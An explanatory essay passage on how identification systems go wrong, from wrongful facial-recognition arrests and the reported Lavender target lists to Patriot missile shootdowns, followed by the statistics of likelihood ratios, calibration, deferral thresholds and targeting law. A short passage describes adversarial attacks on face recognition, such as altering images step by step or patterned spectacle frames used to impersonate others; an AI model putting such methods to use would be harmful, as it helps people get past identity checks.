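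Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Any arrest, justified or not, can add a face that later searches may match. The police told Choudhury that his second arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". This is plausible, because the National Physical Laboratory found that the software had a much higher false positive rate for Asian subjects at one setting, but a difference in averages cannot show what caused a particular match. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* reports that Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection and equality law. The police have apologised for his distress but deny that the arrest was unlawful.

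Nobody knows how often such arrests happen. In June 2026 the ACLU of Florida counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, and said that in more than half of them a witness had picked the wrong person from a lineup. Like the list of DNA cases, this count includes only the mistakes that came to light, so it doesn't show that such arrests are rare, even though FACES alone handles over 8,000 searches a month. Lipps, Dillon, Richardson and Choudhury all lived at least 100 miles from the crime, which made their innocence unusually easy to establish.

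### Alerts and target lists

In the policing cases, weeks or months usually passed between match and arrest, but a gun detection system is meant to produce a response in minutes. On 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged a possible gun in camera footage from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The object was a crisp packet that had been held by Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting for a lift after football practice. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

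The principal told families in a letter that the school system's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. She had not realised it had been cancelled when she reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had functioned as intended. That is hard to accept if the process includes what happens after the review, because the cancellation did not stop the response to the alert.

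Israel's Lavender system reportedly identified people to kill in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the software used surveillance data, such as people's contacts and changes of phone, to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers had checked a random sample of several hundred, found about 90% of the identifications correct, and received approval to use the list widely.

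At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have had little or no connection with an armed group. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so the system would have wrongly marked about one in 600 of the people with no such connection. Both figures describe the same performance, but an officer needs the 10% to judge how likely the next name is to be wrong. Even the 10% applies only to the decision threshold in use when officers drew the sample. Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes defined a militant more loosely, and that the software then marked police and civil defence workers. It also marked people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a phone that once belonged to one.

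Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The accounts of six insiders are substantial evidence, but the insiders were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the software, the sample or the strike records. The 90% accuracy figure is therefore a reported claim that no one outside the army has checked.

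### The Patriot shootdowns

The clearest official record of a machine's misidentification leading to deaths concerns the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi missiles when a British Tornado jet flew back towards its base. According to the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

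The board found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models used worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. It also noted that crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If this crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

Ten days later a Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying a Hornet fighter. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A ballistic missile appeared on the screens, possibly a false track caused by interference between nearby radars. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the system was in auto-fire mode and launched at once, without anyone having decided to fire.

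The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Taken as a false positive probability (FPP), one shootdown per 20,000 or so sorties is very low, but enemy missiles were so rare that friendly aircraft were the targets in two of the eleven engagements, or 18%. The board pointed out that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

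### How far do these failures resemble the DNA errors?

Most of the causes of false DNA matches have a close counterpart among the machine failures.

| Cause | DNA case | Machine case | What might have caught the machine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Easton shared six loci with a burglar | Software matched Dillon to a stranger | Asking how a man 300 miles away could be a regular customer |
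| Misreading | A laboratory took a mixture for Durham's profile | A computer classified a Tornado as a missile | Narrower criteria, or a short delay |
| Mix-up | A technician switched Jackson's sample with his cousin's | Detectives were wrong about which image led to Lipps | Asking West Fargo what it had searched |
| Contamination | Traces of Scott's saliva reached a swab | Interference may have put a missile on the screen before the Hornet died | Comparing the track with other radars |
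| Transfer | Paramedics carried Anderson's DNA to a victim | A militant's old phone reportedly led Lavender to its new owner | Finding out who was using the phone |

Few of the false DNA matches came from coincidence, but chance lookalikes are probably the most common cause of false matches in face searches. Unlike the random match probability (RMP) for DNA, a face comparison score does not measure the risk of a coincidental match. A false match rate of one in a million per comparison would be good for a clear photograph and implausibly good for a phone picture of a screen. Even at that rate, a search of FACES would produce about 38 false matches on average.

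This makes the prior odds especially important. Dillon and Choudhury were both identified through cold hits, and nothing else connected them to the crime, so the match had to overcome prior odds of millions to one against. The investigators seem to have acted as though the odds had started out roughly even. In Kuwait, the Patriot's criteria were also based on a prior, one suited to a sky with many more enemy missiles than there were. In both settings, somebody then treated a number or a symbol as an identification, as the juries in Durham's and Jama's cases did with a DNA match.

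The comparison with DNA fails because the numbers are derived differently. A laboratory can calculate the random match probability (RMP) of a profile it has never seen before from the frequencies of the profile's parts. Nobody can do this for a face, a radar track or a pattern of phone calls. Developers can only measure how often a given score has been wrong on similar material. For Dillon, that would have meant running thousands of searches with photographs of screens. For Lavender, it would have required a reliable, independent list of militants, which is what the army was trying to produce. Until someone does this testing, a score of "93%" has no definite meaning, whereas an RMP has one even though it leaves out laboratory errors.

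The weapons cases differ from the others in how little time people had to act. Dwayne Jackson and Adam Scott were in custody for months or years, during which another test could have cleared them, and the police in Fargo and Jacksonville Beach also had plenty of time before they made an arrest. The Tornado's crew and the soldiers who fired on them had about a minute. Haste is therefore a much better explanation for the Patriot case than for the police errors.

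A face is easier to retest than DNA in one respect, because a search does not use up the image. Fargo could have sent the bank footage for a search on the first day. But running the same bad photograph through the same software would only repeat the result, so a useful retest needs a different image, an independent method or other evidence, such as bank records. A person wrongly picked out for an air strike may not get a retest. Investigators could reconstruct why the computer had misclassified the Tornado only after the aircraft was lost and the two men on board had died.

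## How should a system state its uncertainty about identity?

The officer who investigated Robert Dillon was told of "a 93% match", a comparison score with no definite meaning. A system could instead declare an identification, report a likelihood ratio (LR) or a probability, or return a list of candidates that includes "none of these". Forensic scientists have argued about most of these for decades. Developers can test any of these options on cases with known answers, but the tests are usually weakest for the extreme values that lead people or machines to act.

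### Identifications, likelihood ratios and words

Fingerprint examiners used to claim identifications "to the exclusion of all others", with an error rate of zero. They reasoned that every finger has a unique pattern, so matching prints must come from the same finger. *After Uniqueness* explains that this does not follow even if every finger is unique, because examiners compare smudged and partial impressions rather than the fingers themselves. Every face may be unique too, but people still confuse faces in poor photographs. Professional bodies now advise examiners not to claim that they are infallible.

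Some experts still want to declare an identification when the evidence is very strong. A German group of DNA specialists recommends that once the likelihood ratio (LR) reaches 30 billion, an expert may tell the court there is no reasonable doubt about whose DNA it is. The group would also discard some LRs as high as 1 million. When other forensic scientists objected, the group replied that German courts expect an expert's opinion as well as a number. *Scientific imperialism*, a January 2025 commentary by Biedermann and Kotsoglou, sides with the objectors. It argues that an identification is a decision that depends on the prior odds and on how serious each kind of mistake would be, and that the expert knows neither.

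If each of 8 billion people were equally likely to have left the DNA, a likelihood ratio (LR) of 30 billion would give odds of less than 4 to 1 that the suspect did. Real investigations start from much better odds, but the expert cannot determine from the DNA how much better. An LR of 30 billion is also valid only if the laboratory made no mistake.

A likelihood ratio (LR) keeps the evidence separate from the prior odds, so investigators can use the same figure whether they start with a strong suspicion or none. The approach has spread from DNA to facial comparison, and the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes its widespread adoption by examiners who used to make statements such as "it is a match".

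Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that a likelihood ratio (LR) reflects the personal judgments of whoever calculated it. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies their own prior odds by their own LR, and nothing in the rule justifies substituting an expert's. The expert has to decide who else might have left the trace, how likely each of them is to have done so, and which statistical model to use, and a juror could reasonably decide differently. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at NIST, want experts to calculate the LR under every model that meets a stated standard of reasonableness and report the range. The expert would then repeat this with looser standards, which give wider ranges.

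A juror would probably treat an LR of 1,000 differently on learning that other reasonable models gave anything from 10 to 50,000. Some defenders of LRs reply that such a range makes no sense because an LR already includes the expert's uncertainty. That may be right for the expert's own beliefs, but it doesn't help someone else decide whether to adopt them. Lund and Iyer's objection also counts against a bare identification, which depends on the same modeling choices without showing them.

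The formula behind a reported likelihood ratio (LR) can also be wrong. The US Army laboratory words its fingerprint results as LRs, but Neumann (2019) shows in *Defence Against the Modern Arts* that the laboratory's software calculates something else. An LR divides the share of same-finger pairs that score close to the observed value by the share of different-person pairs that do. The software instead divides the share of same-finger pairs with *lower* scores by the share of different-person pairs with *higher* scores. Suppose 2% of same-finger pairs and 0.01% of different-person pairs score close to the observed value, so the LR is 200. If 60% of same-finger pairs score lower and 0.02% of different-person pairs score higher, the software returns 3,000.

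Examiners who lack data often use words instead of numbers. On one British scale, "strong support" means an LR between 1,000 and 10,000. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, estimated the LRs that correspond to such phrases when face examiners use them. They used tests in which many examiners judged the same pairs of photographs, and compared the spread of answers for same-person and different-person pairs. In one test, 30 of 57 examiners reported strong support for a pair whose LR was only about 27. In two European tests, the highest LR was about 50, but 93% of examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher one. The highest LR in any of the tests was 506.

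Most of these tests had only 20 pairs, and some used pairs chosen to be difficult, so a very clear photograph might still justify "strong support". But examiners had no measurements to back up the phrase. Aggadi and colleagues suspect that DNA evidence, which has far higher likelihood ratios, influenced the scales.

### How people read each format

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, asked 541 Americans, recruited online, to judge a rape case in which either DNA or a shoeprint matched the suspect. An expert described the match with a random match probability (RMP), a likelihood ratio (LR) or a verbal phrase. The evidence was either moderate (an RMP of 1 in 100, or an LR of 100) or very strong (an RMP of 1 in a million, or an LR of a million). When the evidence was a shoeprint, participants' verdicts reflected its strength only if the expert gave an RMP.

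Most participants who heard either kind of number misinterpreted it. They judged whether various statements were correct interpretations of the testimony, including two that wrongly described it as saying how likely the suspect was to be the source. At least one of those two was accepted as correct by 86% of participants who heard a likelihood ratio, 78% of those who heard a random match probability and 26% of those who heard a phrase. On average, participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

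The expert had also said that his figure covered only coincidence, not laboratory error. Participants still thought a laboratory error was less likely when the match was rarer, as if the figure covered both. They read a short case online, and real jurors who discuss the evidence might do better. But the result suggests that a system should include the risk of other errors in the number itself, because a warning beside the number is not enough.

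If a system reported the probability that two images show the same person, nobody would have to convert a likelihood ratio (LR), but the system would have to assume prior odds. Suppose a developer tests a system on pairs of photographs, half of which show the same person, and finds that 99% of the pairs with a certain score show the same person. The LR for that score is 99. If the system is then used on a street where only one pair in 10,000 shows the same person, a pair with that score has about a 1% chance of being a true match. An operator who knows the LR can correct for the different prior odds, but one who sees only "99%" probably won't know to do so.

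### Testing the numbers

To check a system's probabilities, a developer can group test comparisons by stated probability and count how many in each group really show the same person. A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability, and a perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of comparisons in each group:

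ECE = sum over groups of (comparisons in group / all comparisons) × |observed share − stated probability|

The table shows invented results for 10,000 comparisons.

| Stated probability | Comparisons | Same person | Observed share | Gap (percentage points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 168 | 2.1% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 510 | 51% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 900 | 801 | 89% | 1.0 | 0.09 |
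| 99.9% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,569 | | | 0.37 |

A system can have an ECE of only 0.37 percentage points and still make far more mistakes than its owner expects. If it acts only when it states 99.9%, the owner expects one mistake in 1,000 actions and gets one in ten. The comparisons rated 99.9% barely affect the ECE because they make up only 1% of the total.

Wide confidence groups can also hide the problem. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) uses 15 groups of equal width, as many papers do. The top group runs from 93.3% to 100%, so claims of 94% and 99.99% are assessed together.

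Forensic researchers often use the log-likelihood-ratio cost (C<sub>llr</sub>), which penalises confident mistakes more heavily:

C<sub>llr</sub> = ½ × [average of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports an LR of 1 scores 1. For a different-source pair, the term in the average is 1.6 if the LR is 2, 6.7 if it is 100 and 19.9 if it is a million. The score reflects both poor discrimination and poor calibration. To separate them, a tester rescales the LRs to be as accurate as possible without changing their order, then recalculates the score. The new score measures poor discrimination, and the drop from the original score measures poor calibration.

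*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood ratio systems. For face comparison, the log likelihood ratio cost ranged from 0.12 to 1.66. A system that scores above 1 does worse than one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which favours neither hypothesis. The scores depended heavily on the test data, so they do not show which systems are best. None of the DNA publications reported the measure.

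Even C<sub>llr</sub> can fail to reveal errors at extreme LRs. Suppose a system gives an LR of a million for one in every 10,000 different-source pairs. This adds only about 0.001 to C<sub>llr</sub>. But if an LR of a million is accurate, that result is a million times rarer among different-source pairs than among same-source pairs, so LRs that high should occur in at most one in a million different-source pairs. This system produces them at least 100 times too often.

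Testing for such errors takes a lot of data. If a tester checks N independent different-source pairs and finds no LR that high, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence). Checking an LR of a million therefore takes about 3 million pairs. A face recognition developer with a large photograph collection can test that many. According to Neumann, the Army's fingerprint software relies on 2,000 scores from about 100 pairs of prints from different people for each number of matching features, and extrapolates to higher scores with a fitted curve.

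*Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026), a paper on recognising a person seen earlier, attributes false acceptances to extreme outliers among non-matching pairs. Some people on a list also get high match scores with strangers in general, so a threshold that is safe for most people may be unsafe for them.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Developers can convert comparison scores into probabilities with labelled pairs that they did not use to train the system. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to those pairs:

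probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a × score + b)</sup>)

A logistic curve with a slope of 20 and an intercept of −10 converts a match score of 0.5 to a probability of 50%, 0.7 to 98% and 0.9 to 99.97%. If few of the labelled pairs used to fit the curve scored near 0.9, the last figure comes more from the shape of the curve than from evidence.

This kind of rescaling gives every pair with the same score the same probability, which can be wrong for particular groups. Brown and Russell show that a standard method overestimated the chance that a match between Asian faces was correct and underestimated it for White faces. Their alternative, which requires no ethnicity data, also uses the position of the two templates among all possible templates, so two pairs with the same score can get different probabilities.

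The results were mixed. On one benchmark, with the false positive rate set at one in 1,000, the original software recognised 63% of genuine pairs. One version of the new method raised this to 70%, and another lowered it to 45%. Buyers would need to test the version they chose on their own images.

### Lists of candidates and "none of these"

A system can also express uncertainty by returning several names, and conformal prediction is a way to decide how many. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its limits.

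The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%, and collects n past searches with known answers. For each search, the developer scores how badly the true person fitted, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that person. The developer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With α = 10% and 99 past searches, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the system returns everyone to whom the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives Ann 45%, Ben 30%, Carl 15% and Dee 10%, the system returns Ann and Ben.

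The returned list will include the true person at least 90% of the time even if the model is poor, but a poor model will usually return longer lists. The proof assumes that the old and new searches are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. In practice, new searches must come from the same mix of people, cameras and conditions as the old ones.

The 90% guarantee holds only on average, so errors can be concentrated in the cases that matter most. Suppose that in 1,000 searches, 100 return a single name and 40 of those names are wrong. The other 900 return longer lists, and 60 of those omit the true person. The system still meets the guarantee, but anyone who acts only on single names is wrong 40% of the time. Xie and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee 90% for every kind of input without stronger assumptions or unlimited data.

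Standard conformal prediction also assumes that the true person is on the list. If half of the people searched for are absent, Xie and colleagues' theorem shows that sets meant to include the true person 90% of the time can do so at most 50% of the time. Their solution adds a "joker" to the set, representing anyone not seen before, unless the data make a new person sufficiently unlikely. The simplest version ignores the image and counts how many of the n earlier images show someone who appears only once. If there are M of these, it includes the joker when (M + 1)/(n + 1) exceeds the error rate allowed for this step. If everyone has appeared exactly once, the value is 1, so the set always includes the joker. More elaborate versions also use the image.

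*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) instead estimates the chance that the system's decision is wrong, whether it has named someone or rejected everyone.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, seem poor at choosing "none of the above". *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. Six models were nearly as confident in a wrong answer as they had been before, and they gave "none of the above" very little probability, although it was now correct.

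### Distribution shift

A threshold that works on clear photographs can become useless when image quality changes. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, used new photographs of men to search collections of mugshots that sometimes included them and sometimes didn't. With a threshold set on clear photographs, the system correctly determined whether the man was present in 99.8% of searches. When they reduced the new photographs to 14 by 14 pixels and kept the same threshold, the system recognised fewer than 2% of the men who were present, though it accepted almost nobody who was absent.

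An operator who gets no leads may be tempted to lower the threshold. The researchers calculated the best threshold for the tiny images, which a real operator could not do without already knowing the answers. In one collection, the best threshold fell from 0.495 to 0.322, and the system then accepted 35% of the men who were absent. Grother's results for tiny images showed that other software can fail in the opposite way.

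Pangelinan and colleagues also tested a rule that accepts a match only if ten separately trained copies of the software rank the same person first. In the same collection, with the tiny images, the rule wrongly accepted a match for 1.6% of the absent men and found 33% of those present. If half of the people searched for are in the collection, about 95% of accepted searches are for someone in it. If one in 100 is in the collection, the figure falls to about 17%, so prior odds are still needed even with this strict rule.

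The researchers degraded good photographs artificially and tested only images of Black men, so real camera footage may give different results. The ten copies also had the same design and training data, so they may tend to make the same mistakes.

Distribution shift also removes the guarantee of conformal prediction. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes this problem for a method that relies on the same kind of assumption. A system can detect some shifts, for example by comparing the size, sharpness and camera angle of a new image with those of its test images. But it cannot tell from the image how many of the people it searches for are missing from the list.

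### An adversary who chooses the input

A measured false positive rate is an average over images that were not chosen to fool the system, so it is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who looks for exceptions. Suppose software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If a gang of 1,000 people compare their faces with those of 1,000 people allowed into a building, they make a million comparisons and can expect about one match. A gang member who matches can probably get in repeatedly without a disguise.

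An attacker with a copy of the software can also alter an image in small steps, keeping each change that raises the score. Experimenters have used patterned spectacle frames to make face recognition software misidentify the wearer as somebody else. An image that causes an error in one program often does so in others, so agreement between programs protects better against chance errors than against an attacker.

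The aim may also be to have someone else blamed. If the fake card in the Fargo case carried Angela Lipps's photograph, the thief did not need to know anything about the software. Thompson and Newman allow for planted evidence by adding the probability of a frame-up, F, to the formula for the LR:

LR = 1 / [F + RMP × (1 − F) + FPP × (1 − RMP) × (1 − F)]

With a random match probability (RMP) of one in a billion and a false positive probability (FPP) of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio (LR) is about 10,000 if a frame-up is impossible. If the probability of a frame-up (F) is 1 in 100, the LR is about 99. Tests on ordinary images cannot measure F, because it depends on who wants the suspect blamed and what they can do. Testers can hire people to attack a system. A successful attack proves the system is vulnerable, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, because the next attacker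 may be more skilled.

### Can language models judge their own confidence?

A language model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Developers can use held-out data to rescale the model's stated confidence, as they do with comparison scores.

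This can work if the model at least ranks its answers well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it settled.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a task closer to identification, judging an author's age from a piece of writing, and the results were worse. For five of the models, confidence either had no relation to accuracy or was higher for wrong answers. The models that made the worst errors stated confidence of 73% to 88%. For three of the models, a system that sent only low-confidence answers to a person for checking would tend to send correct answers and miss the errors.

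Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models read charts from images. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average confidence was only 89%. In a separate test with documents, the accuracy of six models fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when the relevant files were mixed with irrelevant ones.

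Training can improve calibration without making a model better at noticing its own mistakes. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined a training method that cut one vision-language model's expected calibration error from 40 percentage points to 8, but the model's confidence still barely depended on the quality of its reasoning about the image. The model may have learned only how often it is right overall. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced the method, found that confident wrong answers came mostly from seeing things that were not in the picture.

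Buyers also cannot assume that the next version will be better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated, although two models did better than the human tester.

### What an honest output would contain

The table uses invented numbers to show what a face search could report about its top candidate. The search compares a poor image from a security camera with a million photographs.

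| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The man in the camera image is the man in photograph B. This does not cover what he did. |
| Comparison | Score 0.61; software version 4.2; 1 million photographs searched |
| LR | 9,000, or 1,500 to 20,000 under other reasonable models; the alternative is an unrelated man of similar age and ethnicity |
| Basis | Scores close to 0.61 occurred in 9% of same-person pairs and one in 100,000 different-person pairs, including errors caused by mixed-up files |
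| Test conditions | 5 million comparisons with images of similar size, angle and lighting |
| Prior odds | 1 to 2 million, assuming a 50% chance that the man is in the database and that everyone in it is equally likely |
| Posterior probability | About 1 in 220, or 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 100 across the range of LRs |
| Other candidates | About ten strangers in the database would be expected to score close to 0.61; "none of these" has a probability of about 50% |
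| Not covered | Planted or altered images |

An investigator with other evidence could replace the prior odds. If that evidence made the odds 1 to 10, the same LR would raise them to 900 to 1. If the developer has never tested the software on similar images, the system has no basis for an LR and should abstain.

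## How sure should a system be before it does something irreversible?

A 95% probability that a system has found the right person may be enough to ask that person for a passport, but it is not enough to kill them, because a mistake would do far more harm.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a system must either act on an identification or hold back, and p is the posterior probability that the identification is correct. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong action. If it holds back, it misses the right person or target with probability p, so the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

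p / (1 − p) > cost of a wrong action / cost of a miss

The left side is the posterior odds. If the loss from a wrong action is 1,000 and the loss from a miss is 10, the odds must be above 100 to 1, a probability of 99.0%. The units do not matter, because the formula uses only the ratio of the losses.

A wrong action does more harm if it can't be reversed. Wrongly stopping a traveller at a passport gate is reversible, so the harm might be only 20 on the same scale, which gives a threshold of 2 to 1, or 67%. A miss can also be reversible. If the police will probably get another chance to arrest a suspect, letting him go today does less harm, and the threshold for arresting him rises.

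Lawyers have long used ratios to describe the standard of proof in criminal trials. William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and Thomas Starkie later raised the number to 99. If these ratios compare the harm of convicting an innocent person with the harm of acquitting a guilty one, a juror should convict only when the odds of guilt are above 10 to 1 (91%) by Blackstone's ratio, or 99 to 1 (99%) by Starkie's. Richard Friedman, who co-wrote the 1999 article on database searches, has defended this reading and thinks Starkie's figure is closer to correct.

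The maxims could instead describe results, with ten guilty people going free for each innocent person convicted. A threshold of 10 to 1 does not guarantee that ratio, because the ratio also depends on which cases reach trial. There is also a good argument for demanding more certainty from a machine that kills than from a jury, because a wrongful conviction can sometimes be overturned while the person is alive, as Timothy Durham's was after a new test cleared him.

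### The option to defer

Often the system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) credits this idea to papers C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. In a simple version, every mistake counts as a loss of 1 and abstaining counts as a loss of c. Chow's rule, as *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) states it, is to abstain when the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − c. If abstaining is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form that also works when some mistakes are worse than others. The system should abstain if the expected loss from its own answer is at least the loss from abstaining.

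The table extends the earlier example with a check that costs 1 and settles the person's identity. It gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Probability that the identification is correct | Act alone | Drop the case | Check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | Drop |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1 | Check |
| 99.5% | 5 | 9.95 | 1 | Check |
| 99.95% | 0.5 | 9.995 | 1 | Act |

Acting alone has a lower expected loss than checking only if 1,000 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which requires a probability above 99.9%. Dropping the case has a lower expected loss than checking only if 10 × p is less than 1, which requires a probability below 10%. Between 10% and 99.9%, the system should defer to a person. The option to check therefore raises the odds required for acting alone from 100:1 to 999:1. At 99.5%, for example, the system should act if no one is available to check, but otherwise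 defer.

Lowering the cost of a check widens the range in which the system should defer. If the check costs 0.1, the system should act alone only above 99.99% and drop the case only below 1%. A check that costs more than about 9.9 is never worthwhile, because the expected cost of deciding without it peaks at 9.9, at 99.0%, where acting and dropping the case are about equally costly. These figures assume that the check is always right. If it sometimes approves a false identification, its full cost includes the expected harm from those errors.

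### When no score is high enough

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10 and the system's false positive probability is 1 in 1,000. This caps the likelihood ratio at 1,000, so however high the comparison score, the posterior odds cannot exceed 100 to 1, a probability of about 99.0%. Acting alone requires odds of 999 to 1, so no score could justify it. Even without a check, the system would at best break even.

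With prior odds of 1:10, the developer would need an FPP below about 1 in 10,000 to clear the bar. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 30,000 independent comparisons without a single false positive, in conditions like those the system will work in. With prior odds of 1:1,000, the FPP would have to be below one in a million, and the test would need about 3 million comparisons. Other evidence may be easier to find. If a separate reason to suspect the person raised the prior odds from 1:10 to 1:1, the ceiling would rise to 1,000:1 with the same FPP, just above the bar.

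A poorly calibrated system can also reach the confidence threshold for acting when it should not. If its claims of 99.9% confidence are right only 90% of the time, acting on them by itself will cause, on average, 100 times the expected harm.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. No newer treaty has replaced these rules for autonomous weapons. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*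 (2026).

None of the articles gives a number. The delegates who drafted the Protocol debated how much doubt should prevent an attack and left the matter open (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*). National standards differ, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires a lawful target to be more likely than not, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. It has sometimes adopted stricter policies, such as requiring "near certainty" in 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

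Under the cost rule, Norway's minimum of even odds would be high enough only if attacking a civilian were no worse than sparing an enemy. At the other extreme, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its official commentary on the Protocol, tells attackers to seek more information if they have even slight doubt. Critics call this unrealistic because wartime intelligence is rarely complete. They are right if an attacker can only strike or let the target go. But if the attacker can check first, the ICRC's standard is close to the worked example, in which a system that is 99.5% sure should still check.

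Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, reject any fixed level of certainty. They would allow more doubt when the target is more valuable. In their formula, an attack is lawful if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the harm of hitting a protected person or object by mistake, multiplied by the chance of that harm. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy whatever it hits, the formula simplifies to

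odds of a correct identification > harm of a mistake / (value of the effect × how far hitting the target would achieve it)

How sure a system should be depends on the harm a mistake would do, the benefit of success, and the chance that acting on the right target will bring that benefit. Suppose an attacker wants to kill an insurgent commander to disrupt his forces, but a capable deputy makes this half as likely to work. The odds that the attacker has the right man must then be twice as high as they would otherwise need to be.

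Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically. On its own, it would allow an attack at odds of 1 to 10 that the target is lawful, if attacking it were worth ten times the harm of a mistake. They accept that speculation alone can never justify an attack. Adil Haque, a philosopher and lawyer whose work they discuss, sets a firmer minimum by requiring the attacker to reasonably believe that the target is lawful, whatever its value. Above that minimum, the certainty he requires rises steeply as the target becomes less important, because he considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop someone who might kill.

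### Can a machine apply the rule on doubt?

Sari, a law professor at Exeter, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. If a weapon finds its own targets, nobody can finish the last task before launch. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles an area, detects radar signals and compares them with a stored library. Its operators decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but only the weapon can confirm that a particular signal comes from one.

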